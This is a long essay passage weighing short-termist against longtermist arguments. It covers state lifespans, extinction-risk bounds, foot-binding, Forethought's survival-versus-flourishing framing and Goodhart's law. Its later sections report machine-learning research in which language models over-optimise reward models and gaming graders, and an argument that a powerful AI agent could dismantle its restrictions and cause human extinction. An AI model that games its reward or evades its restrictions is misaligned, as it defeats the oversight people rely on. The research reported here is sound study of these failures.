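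If survival were a sign that a state was well run, the risk of ending should fall with age, because badly run states would end early and leave the well-run ones behind. Instead, the risk rose over states' first two centuries, so they must have been weakening faster than the loss of badly run states could improve the average. It is harder to tell why the risk then levelled off. Old states may have stopped weakening, or they may have kept weakening while the loss of the frailest held the average steady.

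Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans. Kirkus Reviews quotes his averages as 326 years for states and 155 years for the largest states. Kemp co-authored the earlier study with Scheffer, so his figures are not an independent check on it.

A simulation of premodern states in the Old World, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, gives one possible reason why size didn't help. In the model, a state breaks down when its population has grown too large for the number of elite positions. A state that starts with few people takes about 500 years to reach that point, but its successors start with more people and last only about 200. Rivals annex most states before they break down, but few rivals can invade a very large state, and all the largest empires in the model collapse from within.

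Any such count depends on what it means for a state to end. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last, particularly in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of change was high at the start, then steady, then high again. But a change of regime does not always end the state. France has had several republics, two empires and a restored monarchy since 1789, and most people would say it has lasted throughout. According to the University of Exeter's account of Scheffer's study, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

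The short lives of the largest states are weak evidence against large-scale coordination to secure the future. Rulers mostly assembled those states by conquest, and few if any organised them around the distant future. Nearly all the states in these databases, large and small, were organised around the immediate concerns of the people in them, so the data contain no group of longtermist states to compare with the short-termist ones.

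### Failures that left no trace

Suppose that a thousand villages adopt rules for sharing pasture in the year 1400, that the rules make no difference, and that each village's arrangement has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year. About 49 of the arrangements will still exist after 600 years. A historian who visits those 49 villages will find old documents and respected customs, and may well conclude that the rules explain the success. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of learning from what lasted while ignoring similar things that didn't. Ostrom partly guarded against it by also studying failed commons.

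A database of dead states avoids the crudest form of survivorship bias, but some states are more likely to be included than others. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Kemp is aware that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. A state that fell before its people built in stone or kept an archive is probably missing too. If so, the averages overstate how long states usually lasted.

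Even complete dates for how long states lasted would not tell us whether people were better off under them. *The People's History of Collapse*, a forum post about Kemp's book, points out that scholars usually study collapse through what emperors, nobles and the literate left behind, and these people had the most to lose. Farm labourers who no longer had to pay tribute seldom wrote about it. Kemp thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship, though this is open to dispute.

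### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Our species lived without states for about 97 per cent of its history, so human survival cannot have depended on preserving them. When states fell, people usually went on living in the same places.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out what this long survival implies about the risk of dying out. Suppose that humanity faces the same extinction rate, μ, in every year. The probability of surviving for t years is then e<sup>−μt</sup>. Take t as 200,000 years, which is a cautious age for *Homo sapiens*, and look for the rate at which survival would have had only a one-in-a-million chance:

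e<sup>−200,000μ</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>, so μ = 13.8/200,000 ≈ 0.000069.

That is about 1 in 14,000 a year. At any higher rate, our having lasted this long would be even more surprising.

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance of surviving if the rate is that high. The chance that the rate is that high also depends on how plausible high rates were before anyone looked at the record. Still, someone would have to start out extraordinarily confident in a high rate to still believe in it afterwards.

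The bound tightens if we count from an earlier date, or if we rule out any rate that would have made survival less likely than one in ten, rather than one in a million.

| Starting point | Yearly risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
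| 315,000 years ago (older fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years ago (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over a century, the loosest of these limits allows a risk of about 0.7 per cent and the tightest about 0.01 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the extinction risk we face is no higher than the one our ancestors faced. That is reasonable for asteroids, which are no more likely to hit the Earth now than in the Stone Age, but it fails for risks created by technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and applying the same one-in-a-million test to those years rules out only an extinction risk above about 16 per cent a year.

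Human activity can also make an old hazard worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a small asteroid that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack, and a disease that would once have stayed local but now spreads by air travel. The bound still helps in judging such cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest limit. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a similar caution from Baum, that the estimate leaves out how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. For example, scattered foragers might live through a volcanic winter that would starve cities dependent on distant harvests.

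### Could our survival have been luck?

Whatever the true risk of extinction, anyone who calculates it belongs to a species that has survived so far, so a long record of survival might reflect luck instead of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues account for this by adding a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then recalculate how likely a 200,000-year record would be, given that this moment came before extinction.

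In the simplest version, the ability has the same chance of arising every year. The correction is then small. Even if the ability takes almost for ever to arise on average, the limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. For example, if species like ours typically die out after 1,000 years and need a million years on average to produce scientists, the few that produce them in time will nearly always do so early, after 1,000 years or so. Their scientists will therefore look back on a much shorter history than ours do.

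The result changes if scientists cannot appear early. Suppose it takes exactly 195,000 years to produce them. Every species with scientists must then have survived at least that long, so only the most recent 5,000 years of our record carry any information. The limit loosens to about 1 in 360 a year, which is not very reassuring.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed waiting time is implausible because cultural change always involves some chance. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could vary by more than 100,000 years between populations, it was presumably not fixed.

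Farming fits this picture less well. People in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of one another, after humans had gone without it for nearly all their history. An unstable climate may have prevented them from starting earlier. But a tendency to be late isn't enough to invalidate the bound. In a version of the model where the ability requires a series of steps, there would have to be sixteen steps before we should expect a record like ours at the highest permitted risk. The chance of having scientists within the first 100,000 years would also have to be below 0.02 per cent.

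### The view from palaeobiology

Fossils of other species provide a separate check, because humans would be here to study them whether or not those species had lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite typical estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a risk to each species of about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the huge lava floods associated with mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

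By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen as often as every 17,000 years, which is near the limit, but they need not threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Palaeobiologists also study which traits help a species to last. Humans live almost everywhere, are very numerous and eat almost anything, all of which lower extinction risk. Large bodies and long generations sometimes raise it. None of these traits is an institution, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, several times as long as we have so far, presumably without markets or water courts. The human record is therefore good evidence that natural extinction risk is low, but weak evidence that cooperation kept it low.

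*Homo erectus* also died out eventually, as more than 99 per cent of all species have. Our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. Those species may have survived droughts and eruptions well, but they could not have predicted from that how they would fare against us.

### A cruel custom that lasted

Suppose that the species survives and its institutions survive too. People may still live badly under them.

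Foot-binding in China is a well-documented case. Mothers folded the toes of girls as young as five under the sole and kept the feet tightly wrapped for years, which broke bones and left many women unable to walk far. The custom probably began among court dancers around the tenth century. Upper-class families took it up, ordinary families later copied them, and it lasted into the twentieth century.

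The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that foot-binding lasted because it was a convention about marriage. As long as other families bound their daughters' feet, parents who refused damaged their own daughter's chance of a good match. Parents could love their daughter and hate the practice, and still bind her feet. The same mechanism protected the driftwood piles on the Yorkshire coast. Each family that bound its daughters' feet was responding sensibly to its neighbours, and no amount of attention to its near interests would have given it a reason to stop.

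The Qing court banned foot-binding in the 1660s but withdrew the ban within a few years. More than two centuries later, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Together, the promises ensured that girls with unbound feet could find husbands, which removed the penalty for stopping. In some places the custom disappeared within about a generation. Some scholars dispute Mackie's explanation. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, for example, link foot-binding to the value of keeping girls seated at handwork such as spinning, and its decline to factory-made cloth.

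If Mackie is right, the case is evidence against relying on evolved coordination alone, but it doesn't support planning for the distant future. The parents coordinated deliberately, in small groups, for the sake of their own children, and these short-term motives were enough once they had a way to act on them together.

### The Darwinian honeymoon

Defenders of unplanned progress can reply that such customs have been weakening. Over the past few centuries, billions of people have escaped poverty and early death, largely without a common plan. It seems natural to expect this progress to continue.

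*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on the EA Forum, questions that inference. Its premise is that whatever is better at reproducing, spreading and gaining power becomes more common. In the early stages, the easiest way for such a process to grow is to use some existing kind of creature and give it what it wants. During this honeymoon, growth and the creature's welfare rise together. But that creature is unlikely to be the most efficient one possible. Once something more efficient becomes available, growth no longer depends on the creature's welfare, which can then collapse.

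The essay's example is the chicken. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, numbered perhaps tens of millions. By 1700 there may have been a billion domestic chickens, which people fed, sheltered from predators and let out to roam by day. (The essay's figures came from an AI model and were checked by a second copy of it, so they are rough at best.) Farmers had little choice but to let the birds roam, since disease would have spread through a crowded shed. Then antibiotics and vaccines made crowding possible, added vitamin D replaced sunlight, and machines could process millions of birds. Selective breeding produced chickens that grow faster than their hearts and legs can bear. Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* puts the present population at more than 30 billion, so chickens are more successful than ever if success is measured only by population.

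In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, an essay for the *London Review of Books*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between judging progress by the species and judging it by the lives its members lead. Farming may have caused these two measures to diverge for humans as well. *The Darwinian Honeymoon* says that experts tend to think the agricultural revolution lowered human welfare at first, although it allowed far more people to live.

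The argument concerns how much we can learn from past progress, and does not predict that humans will end up like chickens. Suppose two centuries of rising living standards had a 90 per cent chance in a world where progress lasts, and an 80 per cent chance in a world where it later reverses. Someone who started with even odds should then be only about 53 per cent confident that progress will last. These numbers are invented, but early progress is weak evidence of lasting progress whenever it would be about as likely in either world.

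One reader of *The Darwinian Honeymoon* on the forum LessWrong objected that humans, not natural selection, created the factory farm by breeding birds for meat while ignoring their suffering. The chicken example is therefore about what happens to a creature that a stronger one finds useful. Another reader denied that chickens had ever been doing well, because doing well requires some security about the future and a farm animal has none. On that view, the essay has no example of a creature that did well and then stopped doing well. The same reader thought that humans also lack security, since they depend on states and corporations they don't control.

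Another objection is that humans can see trouble coming and act together. One reader imagined people having many generations to agree on a level at which to stop population growth. The essay concedes that humans are far more powerful than chickens, and says the big question is whether they have enough power and competence to stay in control. But it treats losing out to something fitter as the default unless something unprecedented prevents it, such as permanently fixed values or a stable power over the whole world.

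Neither side of that exchange gives much support to leaving the future to evolved coordination. The optimists rely on humanity noticing the problem and steering, and the ways out that the essay describes would require far more steering than that. A short-termist could answer that nothing fitter than humans is about to displace them. That may be true of rival animals or cultures, but it is less obviously true of artificial intelligence, which the essay mentions as one way the honeymoon could end.

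### How much value lies beyond survival

Forethought asks what we would gain by closing the gap between surviving and flourishing. Let S be the chance that humanity survives this century, in Forethought's broad sense, and F the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is S × F. Making survival certain would add (1 − S) × F, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F).

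William MacAskill, who wrote the opening essay, thinks S is above 80 per cent and F is below 10 per cent. At exactly those figures, guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, and perfect flourishing would add 72 per cent, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as guaranteeing survival.

The result depends almost entirely on F. If surviving futures would on average be 90 per cent as good as the best, guaranteed survival would add 18 per cent and perfect flourishing only 8. Forethought therefore needs a reason to think that humanity would otherwise fall far short. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that only a narrow range of futures would be very good. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "eutopia" as one with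 at least 90 per cent of that value. Reaching a eutopia is like sailing to an uninhabited island, which is harder if the island is small and far away.

Part of the essay treats value as the product of separate factors, such as how people treat animals and how they use resources in space. If there are five factors and humanity achieves 80 per cent of what is possible on each, the product is only about 33 per cent. One bad failure can ruin the total even if everything else goes well. A society may also fail without noticing, as many past societies did when they saw little wrong with slavery.

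Forethought says the best argument against prioritising flourishing is that nobody knows how easily we can improve it. So its claim about the size of the possible gain doesn't by itself show where effort does the most good. Forethought also thinks most people already care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, partly because catastrophe threatens them and their families. If so, people acting on short-term motives will neglect flourishing more than survival.

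*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how aiming only at survival could go wrong. Bostrom once suggested that anyone acting for the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In the paper's example, terrorists could soon make a weapon able to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

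If the free future is worth 100, declining the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, but we would still accept it under Bostrom's rule. On these assumptions, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. The example is artificial, since nobody could measure a 5 per cent loss of civilisation's value, but it gives short-termists a longtermist reason to be wary of sacrificing a free society for a small gain in safety.

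Bostrom's rule would be sound if futures fell into two groups, very good ones and nearly worthless ones, with little in between. One reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a counterexample in which an immortal dictator controls the whole world. The dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, so the value of that future could fall almost anywhere between worthless and ideal.

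### Finding good ways of living by experiment

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", so that they can discover in practice which ways of life are worth having. Robert Nozick took the idea further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people found communities, join the ones that suit them and leave the ones that don't. Bad communities would lose their members, and nobody would need to know in advance what the good ones will look like.

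On this view, the target seems narrower than it is partly because people look for a single best way of living. In a society of many groups, each person only has to find a good way of living, so the society doesn't have to find the best one. Vallinder's case for variety and competition between cultures supports this approach.

Social experiments work only if the people harmed by a failed one can leave it or change it. Foot-binding lasted a thousand years in a large society of separate families and villages, but the girls were five years old, too young to leave, and neighbouring families followed the same custom. Nozick recognised that children were a difficulty for his framework. Animals cannot leave a farm either, and people not yet born cannot object to an arrangement that will harm them. A plural society is therefore likely to correct the harms that its free adult members feel, but may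 leave others in place for a very long time.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers an argument that should appeal to short-termists, which is that self-interested people will end up doing good as they grow richer. Suppose someone gets 2√x units of satisfaction from spending £x on themselves and 0.1y from spending £y on moral causes. Another pound spent on themselves adds 1/√x, which falls below the 0.1 they would get from giving it away once x passes 100. They would therefore give away nothing from a fortune of £100, but £999,900 from a fortune of £1 million. If most people have even a weak wish to do good, a rich enough society would devote nearly all its resources to doing good.

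The paper gives reasons to doubt this. Moral causes may not be the only things people never tire of. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems. Many may want to be richer than everyone else, and no amount of wealth can satisfy all of them at once. Those who do spend on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, and fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

A disagreement about how value adds up underlies these arguments. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war ended, nature restored and very little suffering among animals. Most people would probably say that such a society had achieved nearly everything worth achieving. That judgement makes sense if value has a ceiling, so that adding more good lives eventually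 makes little difference. But if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, the common-sense utopia would have only a small fraction of the value of a future that filled many galaxies.

The paper tests this intuition with a gamble. It suggests that nobody should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. As a measure of value, though, refusing that gamble shows only that the common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the alternative, which is compatible with Forethought's low estimates. To show that it is worth at least half, people would have to refuse an even chance of extinction or the best possible future. Many would refuse that too, but they might do so because they don't want to gamble with the lives of everyone now alive, and that reason is little evidence of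 how good the best future would be.

Pluralists tend to assume that good lives come in many forms, that people can usually recognise a good life by living it, and that there is little to regret about a society where nearly everyone lives one. Forethought assumes that a future can be wonderful for everyone in it and still miss most of what was possible. A pluralist could accept this but reply that nobody suffers from what was missed, and that we have no duty to achieve the best possible future.

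In practice the two sides agree more than their theories suggest. Forethought calls it a great mistake to commit ourselves now to any particular vision of the best future. MacAskill wants to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Much of this resembles what Mill argued for. But a pluralist may expect such openness to last without deliberate protection, while *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that governments protect it in advance, for example by putting expiry dates on major treaties and temporarily banning anyone from claiming resources in space.

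## Over-optimisation and why it does harm

The second short-termist premise is that people who push hard for a distant goal tend to damage what they are aiming for. Even careful people with good intentions can do this if they are guided by a proxy that leaves something out, so longtermists can't rely on being sensible to avoid it.

### Two goods and one measure

Suppose a village has twelve units of labour to divide between sea defences, a, and schooling, b. The true value to the villagers is √a + √b, so the two goods matter equally and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The council can measure only √a, and tries to maximise it.

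| Sea defences (a) | Schooling (b) | What the council measures (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.41 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.16 | 4.58 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

Up to a = 6, the measure and true value rise together. After that, the measure keeps rising while true value falls. At a = 10 the village is back where it started, and at a = 12 it is about a quarter worse off than if the council had done nothing.

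*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true value. In the village, that range begins at a = 6. A council at a = 9 is therefore over-optimising, even though the village, at 4.73, is still better off than at the start. Critics of distant goals need to specify whether they think people would have been better off stopping earlier or never starting.

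Over-optimisation is different from error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so pursuing it does no harm. The council's measure is perfectly accurate about sea defences, yet pursuing it too far does harm. Ambition is not the problem either, because a council that knew the true value and insisted on the highest possible figure would stop at a = 6.

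At a = 6, the council's records would show that the measure and the villagers' welfare had always risen together. A proxy's good record therefore gives little assurance about what will happen if people push it further than before.

### When leaving something out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only J of them, where J is less than L. The person benefits from more of any feature, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot then maximises its objective within those limits.

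If this process settles, every feature that the objective omits falls to its minimum, because as long as any of it remains, the robot can trade some away for a little more of a feature that the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome may still be good. If the true value in the village were 3a + b, putting all the labour into sea defences would be right, even though the council ignored schooling.

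Their main theorem states when the outcome must be bad, in the sense of falling below any level of utility one cares to name. It has two conditions:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever that utility is.)
2. At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

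The first condition is usually met through diminishing returns. For example, it holds if the costs and benefits of different features add up, costs never become negligible, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. The loss then occurs regardless of which features the designer included or how the robot works.

The village is a mild case because schooling cannot fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.46. Peace or public trust might fall much further.

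The conditions don't mention time, so a firm pursuing this quarter's sales can meet them as easily as a ministry planning for the year 3000. Distance in time matters more to the remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot to change anything outside its objective. In the village, where all the labour is in use, this would keep b at 10 and a at 2, which prevents the harm but also any gain. Their other remedy is for the person to inspect the results regularly and revise the objective. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. A council that visited its schools every year could stop near a = 6, but yearly visits would not help if neglect took three generations to show.

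### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these mechanisms.

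| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so high scores partly reflect something else. | A coach picks basketball players by height alone. |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not outside it. | The village council moves labour past a = 6. |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. | Prosperous towns have busy railway stations, so a mayor pays people to ride trains. |
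| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy. | A hospital judged on waiting times keeps patients in ambulances so that the clock doesn't start. |

*Embedded Agency*, which supplies the basketball example, treats the regressional form as the easiest to deal with, because statistics can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the change happens outside the range anyone has observed. This is a particular problem for people planning for the distant future, since they have no observations from it. The adversarial form can arise wherever somebody gains from a good score. An agency paid to reduce existential risk would have that incentive, and so would a minister facing an election.

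### Choosing the best-looking option

On its own, the regressional form causes disappointment but not harm. Suppose a foundation compares 1,000 projects whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its estimates contain independent errors with the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest estimate averages about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6.

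Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what such a project is worth. If X is the true value and Z the error, both with an average of zero, then

expected true value = estimate × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Here the variances are equal, so the project is worth about 2.3 on average, half its estimated value. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Even when the estimates are unbiased, whoever picks the highest one tends to pick a project whose value was overestimated.

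Still, 2.3 is far better than the 0 expected from a random choice. If the foundation searched a million projects, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4, so the foundation would be more disappointed but would also have chosen a better project. Halving every estimate would remove the disappointment without changing which project wins.

The curse does harm if the foundation acts on uncorrected estimates. At a cost of 3, the project looks worth funding because its estimate is 4.6, but it loses 0.7 on average. Uncorrected estimates also distort rankings when some are noisier than others. A familiar project with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5, while a speculative one with an estimate of 4 and an error variance of 9 is worth only 0.4. Estimates of effects on the distant future are presumably among the noisier ones, so anyone who ranks projects by raw estimates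 will choose long-term projects too often. The right response is to shrink the noisier estimates more, and some long-term projects may still rank highest after that correction.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, enormous errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, so an enormous estimate may be better evidence of an enormous error than of great value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studied a goal that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with independent errors that followed a power law. As selection became stricter, the expected value of the goal rose, then fell sharply, and finally returned to what a random choice would give.

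El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimated how selective one can safely be in such a case. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures don't apply if value has a heavier tail than the errors in estimating it, in which case even very strict selection works well. Many longtermists think a few options are vastly better than the rest. But their estimates of those options may also contain vast errors, and it is hard to tell which tail is heavier when nobody has seen the results.

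Strict selection can do worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's errors are related to the true values. If the errors are independent, it can waste the effort of choosing but does no worse than chance. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a program can give three answers, of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Without optimisation, it gives the 0.4 answer only 2 per cent of the time, and the average quality is about 0.74. But the 0.4 answer has the highest proxy score, so if the program optimises the proxy hard enough, it gives that answer nearly every time.

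El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, with errors of this kind, the harm can grow without limit even if the errors average zero at every level of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi's follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), describes a case where errors with lighter tails made the goal fall faster, so the tails alone don't determine the harm. It also identifies a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the highest scores while the goal keeps improving.

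El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one way that errors could depend on the choice. A designer picks among 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content, using a test that underestimates how addicted people become to what they have already seen. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, yet the version with the best test score achieved a satisfaction of 986, while the best version available achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a reasonable test can lead to a very poor choice when the thing chosen changes the people who use it.

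### Evidence from machine learning

Machine learning is a good place to study over-optimisation because researchers can optimise a proxy as hard as they like while tracking a better measure. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people at every step would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They optimised against the proxies either by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by training the language model further.

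In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. For the method of keeping the best answer, it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d grows with how far the program's choices have moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it on choices from up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data reduced the damage. They also noted that regressional error of the simple kind in their formula would have let the gold score keep rising, so something else must have contributed to the fall.

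Recent experiments have found the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained to satisfy a grading checklist for medical answers. Its gold score, measured on a different kind of question, peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240, then declined while its checklist score, the proxy, kept rising to 72 per cent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions, while its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

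The gold reward does not always decline as the proxy reward rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, yet the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. This is wasted effort, but not over-optimisation on the strict definition.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that automated judges that reasoned before giving a score did better on fixed tests than judges that answered straight away. However, they usually did worse once a model was being trained to maximise their scores. A measure's accuracy when nobody is aiming at it may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work as a target.

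These results are good evidence that over-optimisation occurs under several methods, but weaker evidence about societies. The gold score is itself a stand-in for what people want. Training also optimises a single number over hundreds of steps, and nobody inside the process can object. Few governments pursue one aim so consistently, and citizens usually object before schooling is cut to zero.

### If nobody knows what to maximise

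The problem also arises in moral philosophy. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned the effective altruism movement that maximisation is perilous, because it means being willing to give up everything else for one aim, and nobody can be sure enough of having picked the right one. His warning applies to any single aim, including the happiness of people now alive.

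The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more extreme worry, based on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about artificial intelligence, that human value is fragile. A powerful optimiser with all our values except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one ideal experience, repeated for ever. Carlsmith traces the general argument for fragility to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values may agree across familiar cases, but an optimiser that searches a vastly larger range of possibilities will find cases where they disagree.

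The same argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would welcome a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky would consider nearly worthless. Carlsmith also borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral theories are like train lines that share a track through the city and end in different towns. Giving to the poor is good under nearly every theory, but the best use of a galaxy differs greatly between them. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, each person has reason to fear everyone else's perfect future, and even the one their future self would choose, since reading one book might slightly change their values.

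Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He says the argument for fragility isn't airtight, because it needs a better account of when and why similar values diverge. He thinks a great many people, given such power, would produce a future much better than a worthless one. He also suggests that if differences between humans turn out not to be fatal, this may be a clue that some differences between humans and machines aren't either.

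If value is fragile, letting anyone shape the whole future according to one set of values is dangerous, even if they mean well towards distant generations. This is a reason to oppose concentrated power, but not to oppose narrower work such as preventing pandemics.

### Pursuing a goal to the point of extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the most extreme version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is the hypothesis that nearly any specified goal would cause human extinction if someone pursued it to the extreme. They have in mind an artificial agent with unlimited power to optimise, and give a representative argument:

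1. Any attempt to specify everything that people value will be imperfect.
2. An agent with an imperfect goal gains by disrupting its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since humans depend on their bodies and environment.
4. Restrictions will not hold a powerful enough agent, which could work through other people, build tools, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

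Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They doubt that current methods can settle it, because a useful model would have to include all these features and still be simple enough to solve.

*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a companion post, separates two claims. The first is that every imperfect goal becomes deadly at some level of optimisation, though that level may differ between goals and be far beyond anything achievable. The second is that there is a single level beyond which nearly all goals are deadly. To use the law against human planners, short-termists must also show that human institutions can reach the dangerous level. The fourth premise is doubtful for a ministry, which depends on its staff, its budget and the public's obedience.

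### Could a correct objective avoid the harm?

Defenders of maximising reply that a correct objective would include schooling, side effects and the planner's own uncertainty, so a planner who maximised it would never choose the harm. In the village, anyone who maximises √a + √b stops at a = 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree that better optimisation is surely justified if the objective completely represents what the person wants.

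Including uncertainty helps. Suppose the council gives a probability p that schooling matters. It then maximises √a + p√b by choosing a = 12/(1 + p²). At p = 0.5 it chooses a = 9.6, and the true value is 4.65, slightly above the starting point. At p = 0.1 it chooses a = 11.9, and the true value falls to 3.79. Maximising does better than leaving things alone only when p is above about 0.45. If the council has never thought of schooling, p is zero and including uncertainty doesn't help.

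An objective can also fail when it rewards a means as if it were an end. In a model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that gets even a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate position may stay there for ever instead of going on to the goal. A society that stockpiled resources for its descendants could make the same mistake if it came to value the stockpile itself.

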